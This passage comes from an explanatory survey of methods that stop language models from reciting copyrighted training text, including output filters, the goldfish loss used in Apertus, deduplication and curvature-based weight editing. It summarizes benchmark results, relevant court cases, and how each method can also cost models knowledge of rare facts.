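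He and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters. They compared methods at settings that closed at least 75 percent of the gap in copying between the two models. In generated biographies, sources supported 53 percent of the claims with Anchored Decoding, 37 percent with MemFree, 20 percent with CP-Fuse and 9 percent with the safe model alone. CP-Fuse was at a disadvantage because it is meant for two equally capable models. Generation took only 1.1 times as long with Anchored Decoding. The averages don't distinguish well-known people from obscure ones, so they can't show whether the remaining errors were mostly about rare facts.

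According to *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), the near access-freeness guarantee covers only individual prompts, not a series, and a model can meet the standard while still enabling someone to copy a work word for word. For instance, a user could ask for a passage in pieces short enough to fit within the limit.

### Copying and retained facts

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) introduced CoTaEval, the first broad comparison of these methods, in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on news articles until it had memorized text from them, then declared some of the articles off limits. They used eight metrics to measure how closely the model's continuations resembled those articles, and also tested how well it still answered questions about the facts in them.

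| Method | Win rate against copying | Facts from blocked articles | Facts from other articles | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 33.0 | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 37.9 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 0.53 |
| Unlearning, gradient difference | 64.1% | 16.9 | 16.2 | 1.00 |
| Unlearning, preference optimization | 66.2% | 28.3 | 24.7 | 1.00 |

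The win rate is the chance that a method's output resembles the original less than another randomly chosen method's output does, on a random example and similarity measure. The fact scores measure word overlap between an answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100. A system prompt here is an instruction not to reproduce copyrighted text. R-CAD looks up the protected passage most similar to the prompt and lowers the probability of words that the passage makes more likely.

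Unlearning, which edits the weights, reduced copying the most but lowered the model's score on facts from the blocked articles by 30 to 58 percent. MemFree lowered the score by about 11 percent and did little against copying, because small changes to the text were enough to avoid an exact match. R-CAD seems to preserve every fact, but mainly because it rarely found a matching passage during the fact test. When Wei and colleagues made sure it always found the right passage, the score dropped from 40.5 to 5.7.

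MemFree reduces accuracy on facts even though it leaves the model's weights alone. A second experiment, in which the model had the article in its prompt, suggests why. MemFree lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's score by 8.1 points on blocked articles and by only 2.3 on others, probably because the filter interfered with names and phrases that the answers shared with the article. Since the score counts matching words, some of these answers may have been right apart from an altered spelling.

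*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended CoTaEval with a method called BloomScrub, which lets the model finish its answer. A Bloom filter of 25-character sequences then finds the copied stretches, and a second model rewrites the answer to remove them. The system repeats this until no long quotation remains, and it can refuse to answer if the rewriting fails. In a test on New York Times articles with a Llama 3.1 model, the longest copied stretch was 542 characters without protection, 73 with MemFree and 54 with BloomScrub. The fact scores were 47.9, 45.0 and 47.8, respectively.

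BloomScrub thus removed more copying than MemFree with almost no loss on the fact test. But that test asked for short answers, which seldom contain long quotations for the rewriter to remove. In longer continuations, ratings of how much of the original's information survived fell slightly, from 2.2 to 2.1 out of 5 on these articles and from 2.8 to 2.5 on a set of CNN articles. When the system refused to answer if a quotation longer than 50 characters remained, it eliminated such quotations completely. It presumably refused about 11 percent of requests on the first set and 6 percent on the second, since those shares of answers still contained such a quotation after rewriting.

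*SCOPE* (2025) acts on the model's internal representations instead of its output. It reports the best average win rate at reducing copying among the methods it compared on CoTaEval's news articles, and the model's general ability stayed close to that of the unprotected model.

### Text that has to be exact

A model can usually still convey a fact when a filter blocks the original wording, because it can put the fact in other words. But some text, such as a statute, a safety label or standard code, is useful only in its exact wording. If the lighthouse sentence had been a medicine label limiting patients to eleven tablets a day, the filtered output would have given the limit as twelve.

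Ippolito and colleagues provide the best available measurements of wrongful blocking. They counted how many correct answers from standard tests contained a 10-gram that MemFree would block.

| Test | Answers with at least one blocked 10-gram | Share of all 10-grams blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of US bills | 88.6% | 3.0% |
| Summaries of medical papers | 92.3% | 1.7% |
| Questions about Wikipedia articles (SQuAD 2.0) | 1.1% | 5.9% |
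| Descriptions in Russian (WebNLG) | 99.6% | 42.9% |

False positives inflate the figures in the first two rows. A 200-token summary contains 191 overlapping 10-grams, so the Bloom filter's 1 percent error rate would by itself flag at least one 10-gram in about 85 percent of such summaries. The share of 10-grams flagged in excess of that 1 percent is more informative, and it was about 2 percent in the bill summaries and 0.7 percent in the medical ones. Many of the real matches in the bill summaries were titles of laws, such as the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974.

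Blocking copied text had little effect on short factual answers. Only a tenth of the SQuAD answers were long enough to contain a 10-gram, and a filter would have changed about one answer in ninety. The affected answers were mostly long names. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose 62-character name is long enough to count as a copied quotation in their test. BloomScrub's rewriter can leave such a name in place, but MemFree can't.

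The Russian result shows that blocking copied text does harm some uncommon cases. GPT-Neo's vocabulary was designed for English, so it splits Russian words into many small tokens, and ten tokens may cover only a word or two. A filter that counts tokens will therefore block ordinary phrases in any language that the vocabulary represents poorly. Rare chemical and medical terms also tend to split into many tokens, so they may have the same problem. Counting characters, as BloomScrub does, largely avoids this.

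Ippolito and colleagues did not test dosage tables or safety labels, but their error rate gives some idea of the danger. If a table has 100 numbers of one token each, a 1 percent error rate will change one of them on average, even if the table isn't in the index. Doubling the Bloom filter's memory lowers the rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but doesn't help with tables that are in the index. If the developer indexes text that occurs often, standard texts such as official warnings and software licenses are especially likely to be included, because they appear on thousands of pages.

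The developer can leave such texts out of the index, as Ippolito and colleagues suggest for legal documents and Wikipedia. An index limited to works whose owners have complained would also contain few statutes. For any exact text that stays in the index, refusing is safer than substituting, because a user notices a missing table but may not notice a wrong number in it. Copilot's filter hides matching suggestions, so the programmer loses some convenience but doesn't get altered code.

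### What stays in the weights

A filter is part of the software around a model, so it blocks copied text only in systems that run it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filter out.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured what such users could get. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers used for training. Half were a random sample, and the researchers chose the rest, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, each time giving the model 50 tokens of the text and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. The table shows how much of two books lay in passages for which that probability was at least 1%, or at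 least 50%.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Most models had memorized little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, but it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Cooper and colleagues also ran the test on books published after the Llama models' training, to check that good guesses were not being counted as memorized text. They found only copyright notices and popular quotations.

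The heavily memorized books in this sample are mostly famous ones, which other websites quote at length. Removing them from the weights would therefore target some of the most common text in the training data. Whether a developer has to remove them or can rely on a filter is partly a legal question.

### Whether the weights are a copy

Copyright suits over language models raise three main issues: whether developers may train on protected works, whether the trained model is a copy of those works, and whether its outputs infringe. A filter that blocks copied text in outputs directly addresses only the third issue.

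US trial courts have disagreed about whether training on copyrighted text is fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In 2025, the courts in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* held that training language models on books was fair use, though the *Kadrey* court stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, another court rejected the defense, mainly because Ross was building a competitor to Thomson Reuters' legal research service. A New York court has allowed claims against OpenAI over its models' outputs, brought by the New York Times and others, to go forward.

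In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite results on whether a model itself can be an infringing copy. A Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights organization, finding that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics. In London, the High Court held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. Both are first-instance rulings, so higher courts may still change the law. Lemley and Cooper counted more than 100 pending suits over generative AI in August 2026, and no US court had yet decided whether memorized text makes a model a copy. US courts had rejected only the broader claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data.

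Lemley and Cooper think courts applying current law will most likely take a functional view, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract, though they find this unsatisfying as policy. A good filter might then be enough for a chatbot that people can use only through the company's website, if the court looks at what users can obtain. A filter would help much less for a model with downloadable weights.

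Courts would also have to decide what counts as straightforward. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues report that greedy decoding often produces a near-copy of a passage on the first try, even when the chance of an exact copy is only 1 in 1,000.

The alternative view is that stored text is a copy even if nobody can extract it, because the statute's definition covers any fixed form from which a work can be reproduced. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that memorized text in weights meets this definition. The Munich ruling supports this view, but the lyrics in that case had also appeared in ChatGPT's answers, so it doesn't settle how the court would treat text that a filter keeps from users. A copy in the weights might still be fair use. If it isn't, a court could order the developer to destroy the model, as courts have done with bootleg DVDs, even if a filter blocked the text. To avoid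 that, the developer would have to keep the text out of the weights during training or remove it afterward, and either could also remove rare facts that a filter would leave intact.

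## Training that skips some tokens: the goldfish loss and Apertus

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, proposed the goldfish loss to keep models from reciting their training text. It trains a model on a passage but skips a fixed share of the tokens, the same ones every time. The model never learns to produce those tokens there, so it can't recite the passage. But if a skipped token is the only one carrying a rare fact, the model may not learn the fact either.

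### Skipping the same tokens every time

An ordinary training loss measures how badly the model predicts every token of a text. The goldfish loss counts only some of the tokens:

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token, Gᵢ is 1 if the loss includes that token and 0 if it skips it, and |G| is the number of included tokens. On average, the loss skips one token in k. The model still reads skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict them at that point.

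The goldfish loss skips the same tokens each time a passage is repeated in training. If it skipped different tokens each time, a model that saw a passage 50 times would eventually learn all of it. To choose which tokens to skip, the loss uses a hash, a function that turns the preceding h tokens into a number between 0 and 1. The number looks random but is always the same for the same tokens, and the loss skips the next token if the number is below 1/k.

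This example reuses the sentence about the lighthouse keeper, with one word per token, h = 3, k = 4 and invented hash values.

| Word | Three words before it | Hash | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| counted | The lighthouse keeper | 0.71 | yes |
| eleven | lighthouse keeper counted | 0.13 | no |
| gulls | keeper counted eleven | 0.58 | yes |
| before | counted eleven gulls | 0.92 | yes |
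| breakfast | eleven gulls before | 0.36 | yes |

Given "The lighthouse keeper", the trained model continues with "counted", but the next token was skipped in training, so it might produce "the" instead of "eleven". It has learned to write "gulls" after "keeper counted eleven" but not after "keeper counted the", so it may go on to "ships in the harbor". A model can sometimes return to the original text after one wrong word, as with the output filter, but here it soon reaches another skipped token.

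Skipping tokens reduces verbatim reproduction more for long passages than for short ones. Hans and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each memorized token with 99.9 percent probability, and so reproduces a 256-token passage 77 percent of the time. If the loss skipped a third of the tokens and the model predicts each of those with 95 percent probability, the figure falls to about 1 percent. For a 16-token phrase, it falls only from 98 to 75 percent.

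The choice of h affects whether a model learns facts as well as whether it copies text. With h = 7, a model might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power", because the same seven tokens come before "Power" wherever the full name appears. Hans and colleagues set h to 13, since sequences that long rarely repeat outside copied text.

### The original tests

Hans and colleagues first tried to force memorization by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 100 Wikipedia articles, repeating each article 100 times. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss at k = 4. In a more realistic test, they trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens of web text, with 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. With k at 3 or 4, the models' continuations overlapped with the originals about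 as much as those of a model that had never seen the passages. For k = 4, 81 percent of the continuations first differed from the original at a skipped token, which supports the explanation above.

The models still learned much of the content. In the test with 100 articles, the goldfish model's continuations scored 75 percent on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 97 percent for ordinary training and 5 percent for a model that had not trained on the articles. Hans and colleagues conclude that such models can leak paraphrases. They also found that an attacker could still tell which Wikipedia passages the smaller models had trained on. One attack identified 88.5 percent of them at k = 4, with one false alarm per 1,000 unused passages. This is a privacy weakness, but it also means that the models kept a lot of specific information that they could not reproduce word for word.

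The loss slows training slightly, because the model learns from fewer tokens. At k = 4, a model must process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. With those extra tokens, it predicted new text as well as an ordinary model. Average scores on standard tests were also about the same, but the tests did not score rare facts separately from common ones.

### Apertus

In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used the goldfish loss on a much larger scale. Apertus is a family of open models from a Swiss project led by EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It has versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The team set h to 50 and k to 50, so the loss skipped only 2 percent of tokens.

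To test recitation, the team added passages from Project Gutenberg, a collection of public-domain books, to the training data between 1 and 128 times. It then gave the models the first 50 to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens they generated with the original. It scored the match with Rouge-L, which takes the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the original's. Unrelated Gutenberg texts score about 0.18. For passages repeated 128 times, with the longest prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.184 and the 70-billion-parameter model 0.194. For passages that were not in the training data, they scored 0.182 and 0.186.

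Under greedy decoding, the models often fell into repetitive loops, which can lower the memorization score even if the training gave no protection. The team therefore reran the test with random sampling, which produced varied text, and the 70-billion-parameter model's scores stayed at the baseline.

The goldfish loss is probably not the only reason for these low scores. When it skips one token in 50, a model that has learned all the others should recite about 50 tokens before its first gap. But the 70-billion-parameter model's longest unbroken match after 128 repetitions averaged six or seven tokens, compared with five for unseen passages. The team spread the repetitions over trillions of tokens of other text, so the model may have forgotten much of each passage before the next copy arrived. The team reports no Apertus model trained without the goldfish loss, so the size of each effect is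 unknown.

The method failed for 22 of 10,672 test passages, where the overlap was 0.7 or higher. All 22 came from widely copied works, including the Bible, the US Constitution, Shakespeare's plays and Keats's poems. Web pages break lines in these texts at different places, and a single extra line break among the preceding 50 tokens changes the hash. A token that the loss skips in one version then counts in another, so the model can learn the whole passage.

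### Factual tests and the one controlled comparison

The team compared Apertus with other open models of the time on seven tests of factual knowledge. Two of these are MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and INCLUDE, which has regional questions in 44 languages. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers before chatbot training.

| Model | Average of seven tests | MMLU | INCLUDE |
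|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 56.9 | 61.6 | 54.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 51.6 | 60.5 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 63.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6 | 71.9 | 53.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 58.9 | 65.2 | 57.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 62.0 | 71.9 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.7 | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.5 | 83.3 | 69.7 |

The smaller Apertus model did well for its size, especially on regional questions, so skipping 2 percent of tokens can't have ruined its factual recall. The larger, 70-billion-parameter model did worse than its competitors and averaged only 2 points more than the smaller one, whereas Llama 3.1 gained 13.5 points from a similar increase in size. The team suspects that it set the larger model's learning rate too low, so the goldfish loss may not be the cause. Apertus and its competitors also differ in training data, languages and architecture. For instance, Apertus's training data excluded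 websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, which may have reduced its knowledge. The table therefore can't isolate the effect of the loss.

One comparison does isolate it. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained pairs of Llama-style models on the same 83 billion tokens, one with the ordinary loss and one with Apertus's version of the goldfish loss. The conference version of the Apertus report, by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2026), cites these results to justify the choice of k. For the largest pair, with 8 billion parameters, they were as follows:

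| | Ordinary loss | Goldfish loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rouge-L after 128 repetitions, 50-token prompt | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 13.15 | 12.44 |
| Easy school science questions (ARC) | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU | 24.5% | 27.0% |

The goldfish loss prevented most of the recitation, and the model became slightly better at predicting Wikipedia text. Results for the smaller pairs differed by a point or two in both directions.

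This is good evidence that the goldfish loss doesn't harm general ability, but very weak evidence about whether it harms knowledge of facts. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25 percent right, and all six models scored between 23 and 27 percent. They had learned too little for MMLU to detect a drop in knowledge. The science questions mostly test common facts that many texts explain, not rare ones.

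### The chance that a rare fact disappears

Suppose a single token carries a fact, like "eleven" in the lighthouse sentence, and the fact appears in only one wording. The loss skips that token with probability 1/k. If it does, it skips the token in every copy, so extra copies don't reduce the risk of missing the fact. If the fact appears in m wordings whose hashes are independent, the loss skips the token in all of them with probability 1/kᵐ.

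Many facts, such as a long drug name or a dose with its unit, take several tokens. The table gives the chance that the loss skips at least one token of a four-token fact in every wording.

| | One wording | Two wordings | Three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4, one token | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| k = 4, four tokens | 68% | 23% | 6.1% |
| k = 50 (Apertus), one token | 2% | 0.04% | 0.0008% |
| k = 50 (Apertus), four tokens | 7.8% | 0.16% | 0.003% |

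These risks are calculated rather than measured. A model may still predict a skipped token correctly, such as the end of a drug name that appears in other training texts. The skipped token also remains in the context, so the model may learn something from the tokens that follow it. However, a model often fails to learn a fact from a single mention even when the loss includes every token.

At k = 4, the goldfish loss would put a substantial share of rare facts at risk. At Apertus's setting, the risk is small for a fact with one wording and negligible for a fact with two. The loss would almost certainly include the key token of the drug interaction in at least one of the two papers that describe it.

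Two wordings count as different here if any of the preceding h tokens differ. With h = 50, those tokens usually reach back into the previous sentence, so two articles can state a fact in identical words and still have different hashes. The same property let Apertus memorize parts of the Bible. With a larger h, the model is more likely to be trained on every fact somewhere, but also on every token of a much-copied passage.

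The loss can also remove common facts, because the number of wordings matters more than the number of copies. A standard warning label may appear on thousands of pages, always with the same text before the maximum dose. If the loss skips the dose on one page, it skips it on all of them. Unless other texts state the dose in different words, the model won't learn it. Hans and colleagues note that a developer can apply the loss only to documents from high-risk sources, so the model would still train on every token of such labels.

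Losing these facts would barely lower ordinary test scores. Suppose a tenth of a test's questions depend on one-token facts with a single wording, and the model would answer all of those questions correctly if training skipped no tokens. Apertus's setting would lower its score by at most 0.2 points, and k = 4 would lower it by at most 2.5.

A better test would compare recall of rare and common facts in two models that differ only in their training loss. No one appears to have published such a test. It could use the method of *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), which counted how often facts occur in the training data of an OLMo model and found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of the count and recall. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) made a rough comparison by frequency for a method that edits a model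 after training.

Apertus would be a convenient model to study because its developers released the training data and code. Researchers could work out which tokens the loss skipped and test whether the model fails on the facts those tokens carry. They would first have to confirm how the software chose the tokens. One passage of the Apertus report describes a new random choice for every batch, but the report's algorithm and its analysis of the failures describe a fixed hash. With a new choice each time, tokens skipped in one repetition of a fact would be trained on in others.

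### Removing duplicates or moving passages

Deduplication reduces recitation without skipping any tokens. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Katherine Lee and colleagues, 2022) was an influential early study of the method. According to Xu and colleagues, it found that removing duplicates and near-duplicates greatly reduced memorization and preserved performance on other tasks.

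Experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that deduplication alone would have to be more thorough for larger models. With the ordinary loss, their 8-billion-parameter model showed almost no recitation of passages repeated up to eight times in training. Recitation began at about 16 repetitions in that model, about 32 in the 3-billion model and about 64 in the 1-billion model. If this trend continues, a 70-billion model might start after two or three, so its developer would have to find nearly every copy of a passage. That is difficult for a famous book, which other pages quote in pieces and in many formats.

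For rare facts, deleting exact copies is safer than the goldfish loss, because the remaining copy still contains every token. It may weaken a fact that had many copies but only one wording, though the experiments with invented events suggest that such copies help recitation more than recall. Deleting near-duplicates would remove the variants that let Apertus memorize the Bible, but it may also remove a rare fact's second wording, which makes it riskier in combination with the goldfish loss. At Apertus's setting, the loss has a 0.04 percent chance of hiding a one-token fact that appears in two wordings, and a 2 percent chance if only one wording remains.

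Xu and colleagues also found a way to reduce recitation while training on every token. Their models recited a passage best when it came at the very start of the training sequence, so the researchers put 4,000 tokens of unrelated text in front of it. After 128 repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model's Rouge-L score was 0.18, compared with 0.97 without the change. Its perplexity on the passages fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.6 after 128, so it had still learned a lot about them. This method is attractive for rare cases because it hides no facts from the model, but the researchers did not measure factual recall. A user might also be able to extract more of the text by putting thousands of other tokens before the prompt.

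### Correcting only the tokens that give recitation away

The goldfish loss chooses which tokens to skip without regard to their content, so many of the skipped tokens are words like "the". In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) try to intervene only where a model is drawing on a particular training text. Their method runs while the model generates text and leaves the weights unchanged, so it is closer to an output filter than to a training method.

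To find the right places, they compare the model with a reference model that knows the subject but has seen less of the text in question. The signal for each token is its excess likelihood:

ω = log P(token, model) − log P(token, reference)

Their example is the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Both models give "is" a high probability, so its signal is near zero. Only a model trained on the number gives its digits a high probability. If the reference gives a digit a probability of 10 percent and the model gives it 99 percent, the signal is about 2.3. Across twelve combinations of models and data sets, the top tenth of positions accounted for between 30 and 89 percent of the total positive signal.

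The researchers use this signal before deployment to find patterns in the model's internal activity that occur when the signal is high. During generation, the software adjusts the activity only when those patterns are strong enough, and it does not need to run the reference model. Zhang and colleagues report that this suppressed memorization about as well as strong existing methods and, in several settings, did less harm to other abilities.

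For rare facts, however, precise targeting could be worse than the goldfish loss, which skips tokens whether or not the model has memorized them. A rare fact looks much like Alice's phone number, since the model gives it a much higher probability than the reference does. If the reference gives the correct effect of a drug interaction a probability of 1 percent and the model gives it 90 percent, the signal is 4.5, about twice as strong as for the phone digit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single high value can reflect legitimate learning, so they also tested a version that requires two high values in a row. That might spare a fact of one token but not a long drug name. The fact would still be in the weights, and a developer could recover it by switching the correction off.

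## Cutting memorized text out of a trained model

If a trained model recites protected text, its developer can try to remove that text from the weights. Unlike an output filter, this edit also works in copies that people download and run themselves. But the model may store rare facts in much the same way as the passages it recites, so removing a passage could also remove some of those facts.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, edited a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to remove memorized text without specifying which passages. They then measured what else the model had lost.

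### Why memorized text lies in flat directions

A direction in a model's weights is a way of changing them together, raising some and lowering others in fixed proportions. A direction has high curvature if a small change along it raises the loss steeply, and it is flat if the loss hardly changes. For a single memorized passage, some directions are very sharply curved, because even a small change along them breaks exact recitation.

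A direction that stores one memorized passage can have high curvature for that passage but low curvature averaged over many texts. Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 passages, each through its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the other 999. The average curvature of each direction is then only 0.1. A direction that the model uses for grammar might have a curvature of just 2 for every passage, so its average is also 2, or twenty times as high. Directions with low average curvature are therefore those that few texts depend on.

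Recited passages fit that description, but so does a drug interaction that only two papers mention. An edit that deletes flat directions should therefore put rare facts at risk.

### The edit, step by step

Measuring curvature exactly would take a number for every pair of weights, which is far too many. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix separately. A weight matrix is a grid of weights that turns one list of numbers into another. The edit has four steps:

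1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. For each matrix, record the activations, which are the numbers going in, and the gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to changes in the numbers coming out.
2. Find the main directions in which the activations vary, and do the same for the gradients. Each direction has an eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the data use it.
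3. Rewrite the matrix as a sum of components, one for each pair of a gradient direction and an activation direction. A component's curvature is approximately the product of the two eigenvalues.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, here 60 percent. Set the rest to zero and put the matrix back together.

The matrix is W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where uᵢ is a gradient direction with eigenvalue λᵢ, vⱼ is an activation direction with eigenvalue μⱼ, and Cᵢⱼ is the size of the component. The edit sets Cᵢⱼ to zero wherever λᵢμⱼ is too small. The table shows the products for a tiny matrix with invented eigenvalues.

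| | Activation direction, 8 | Activation direction, 1 | Activation direction, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction, 6 | 48 | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient direction, 3 | 24 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient direction, 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The total is 100. The two largest components add up to 72, which is more than 60, so the edit deletes the other seven. So keeping 60 percent of the curvature can mean discarding most of the components.

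Merullo and colleagues edited the part called the MLP in layers 23 to 25 of the model's 32, where earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge. They used known memorized passages to choose the layers and the 60 percent threshold, but the edit needs only ordinary text. A fact that appears a few times in the whole training set will probably be missing from a sample of 20 million tokens, so the statistics provide no basis for keeping the components needed to recall it.

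### Recitation before and after

The team tested the edit on passages that the original model could recite. For training text, the model received 64 tokens and had to produce the next 48. For famous historical quotations, which the team had not used to tune the edit, it had to produce the last eight tokens.

The comparison method was Balanced Subnet, from *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024), where it performed best among 17 ways to reduce memorization. It starts from a list of passages to forget and learns which individual weights to switch off so that the loss rises on those passages but stays low on other text.

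| | Exact recitation, training text | Exact recitation, quotations | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

Balanced Subnet worked well on the kind of text it had trained on but left most of the quotations intact. The K-FAC edit removed most of both kinds of text but raised perplexity by 20 percent. It also left the model more coherent than Balanced Subnet did. When Balanced Subnet suppressed a passage, the model often just repeated the word "measure".

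After the K-FAC edit, the model still recited 8.8 percent of the training passages and 23.8 percent of the quotations, counting near-copies. Given the opening of the first Harry Potter book, it inserted "London" after "Privet Drive" and then continued the original sentence. It also continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the starting point of the prompts, the average longest exact match grew from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. They do not claim to have erased the memorized text, and they expect further training could bring some of it back.

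### Facts, arithmetic and logic

The team then gave the edited model a range of other tasks and compared its scores with those of the original.

| Kind of task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy math | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the edit lowered accuracy from 78.0 to 64.8 percent when the model had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0 to 72.0 percent when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. The edit therefore damaged the model's recall of facts more than its ability to use facts given in the prompt.

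The edit harmed arithmetic even more. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same reasoning as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Either the model had memorized many sums, or precise calculation needs weight directions that the model rarely uses for other text. Logic did not depend on such directions, and accuracy on true-or-false expressions rose from 76.4 to 81.2 percent.

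Changes on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, were similarly uneven. The average score fell by 2.6 points, but math fell by 7.6, health by 4.4 and chemistry by 4.2, while computer science and psychology rose slightly.

Balanced Subnet did less damage to factual recall than the K-FAC edit. It lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on TriviaQA and 2.8 on PopQA, both closed-book tests, compared with 13.2 and 20.9 for the K-FAC edit. (On a third closed-book test, its listed score is 0.268, against 74.9 for the original model, which may be a difference in scale.) Switching off weights chosen for particular passages seems to preserve more facts than deleting everything that is rarely used, but passages that were not targeted often remain memorized.

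### Rarer relations lose more

Merullo and colleagues also tested which kinds of facts the model lost, since the closed-book average doesn't show this. They used a data set of 26 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, and ordered them roughly by how often the paired names appear together in training text. Accuracy on the most frequent relations, including largest cities and the lead singers of bands, rose or fell by a few points at most. It fell much further on the least frequent ones, and for the relation between companies and their chief executives it dropped by 78 percent relative to its original level.

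This is the most direct evidence that editing the weights harms rare knowledge specifically, as the curvature argument predicts, but it has several weaknesses. The relations are ordered by how regularly an earlier OLMo model, trained on different data, represented them, which is only a proxy for frequency. The comparison is also between kinds of fact, not between well-known and obscure companies. Chief executives change, so training texts disagree about them, and the model may have learned these facts weakly for that reason. Finally, the drop is relative to the original score, so a small loss looks large if that score was low.

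A stronger test would use facts of a single kind, count how often each appears in OLMo 2's public training data, and compare the drop in accuracy between rare and common facts that the model initially recalled equally well.

Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, the company's own explanation of the work, acknowledges that the edit can be "heavy-handed". It suggests editing the model first and then training useful abilities back in. This is feasible for arithmetic, because a developer can generate endless new examples, but harder for rare facts, because the developer would need to know which ones the edit had removed.

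### Why a vision model improved

The same edit made an image classifier more accurate, which seems to contradict the theory that models must memorize rare examples. Merullo and colleagues trained the classifier on ImageNet with random labels on 10 percent of the training images. The classifier could fit those labels only by memorizing them, and it did so for 81.6 percent of the mislabeled images. The edit reduced that share to 3.5 percent and raised the share of these images given their true label from 10.5 to 66.5 percent. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent.

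The memorized labels were noise, so forgetting them could only help. Once a false label was forgotten, the network usually classified the image correctly, so it had evidently learned the true classes from the correctly labeled images. Feldman's theorem predicts a loss in a different situation, where the memorized label is correct and can't be inferred from the rest of the data.

The edit also repaired only part of the harm from the random labels, since a classifier trained without them reached 77.2 percent. Editing that classifier and checking its accuracy on unusual images would test the long-tail theory much better, because most of the labels it memorized would be correct.

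### Is recitation a separate ability?

The K-FAC results suggest that recitation is partly separate from reasoning in a model's weights. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that recitation is instead entangled with general language ability. They continued training two copies of each partly trained Pythia model on data that differed only in whether it included certain new passages. Comparing the copies showed what each model would have done without seeing a passage.

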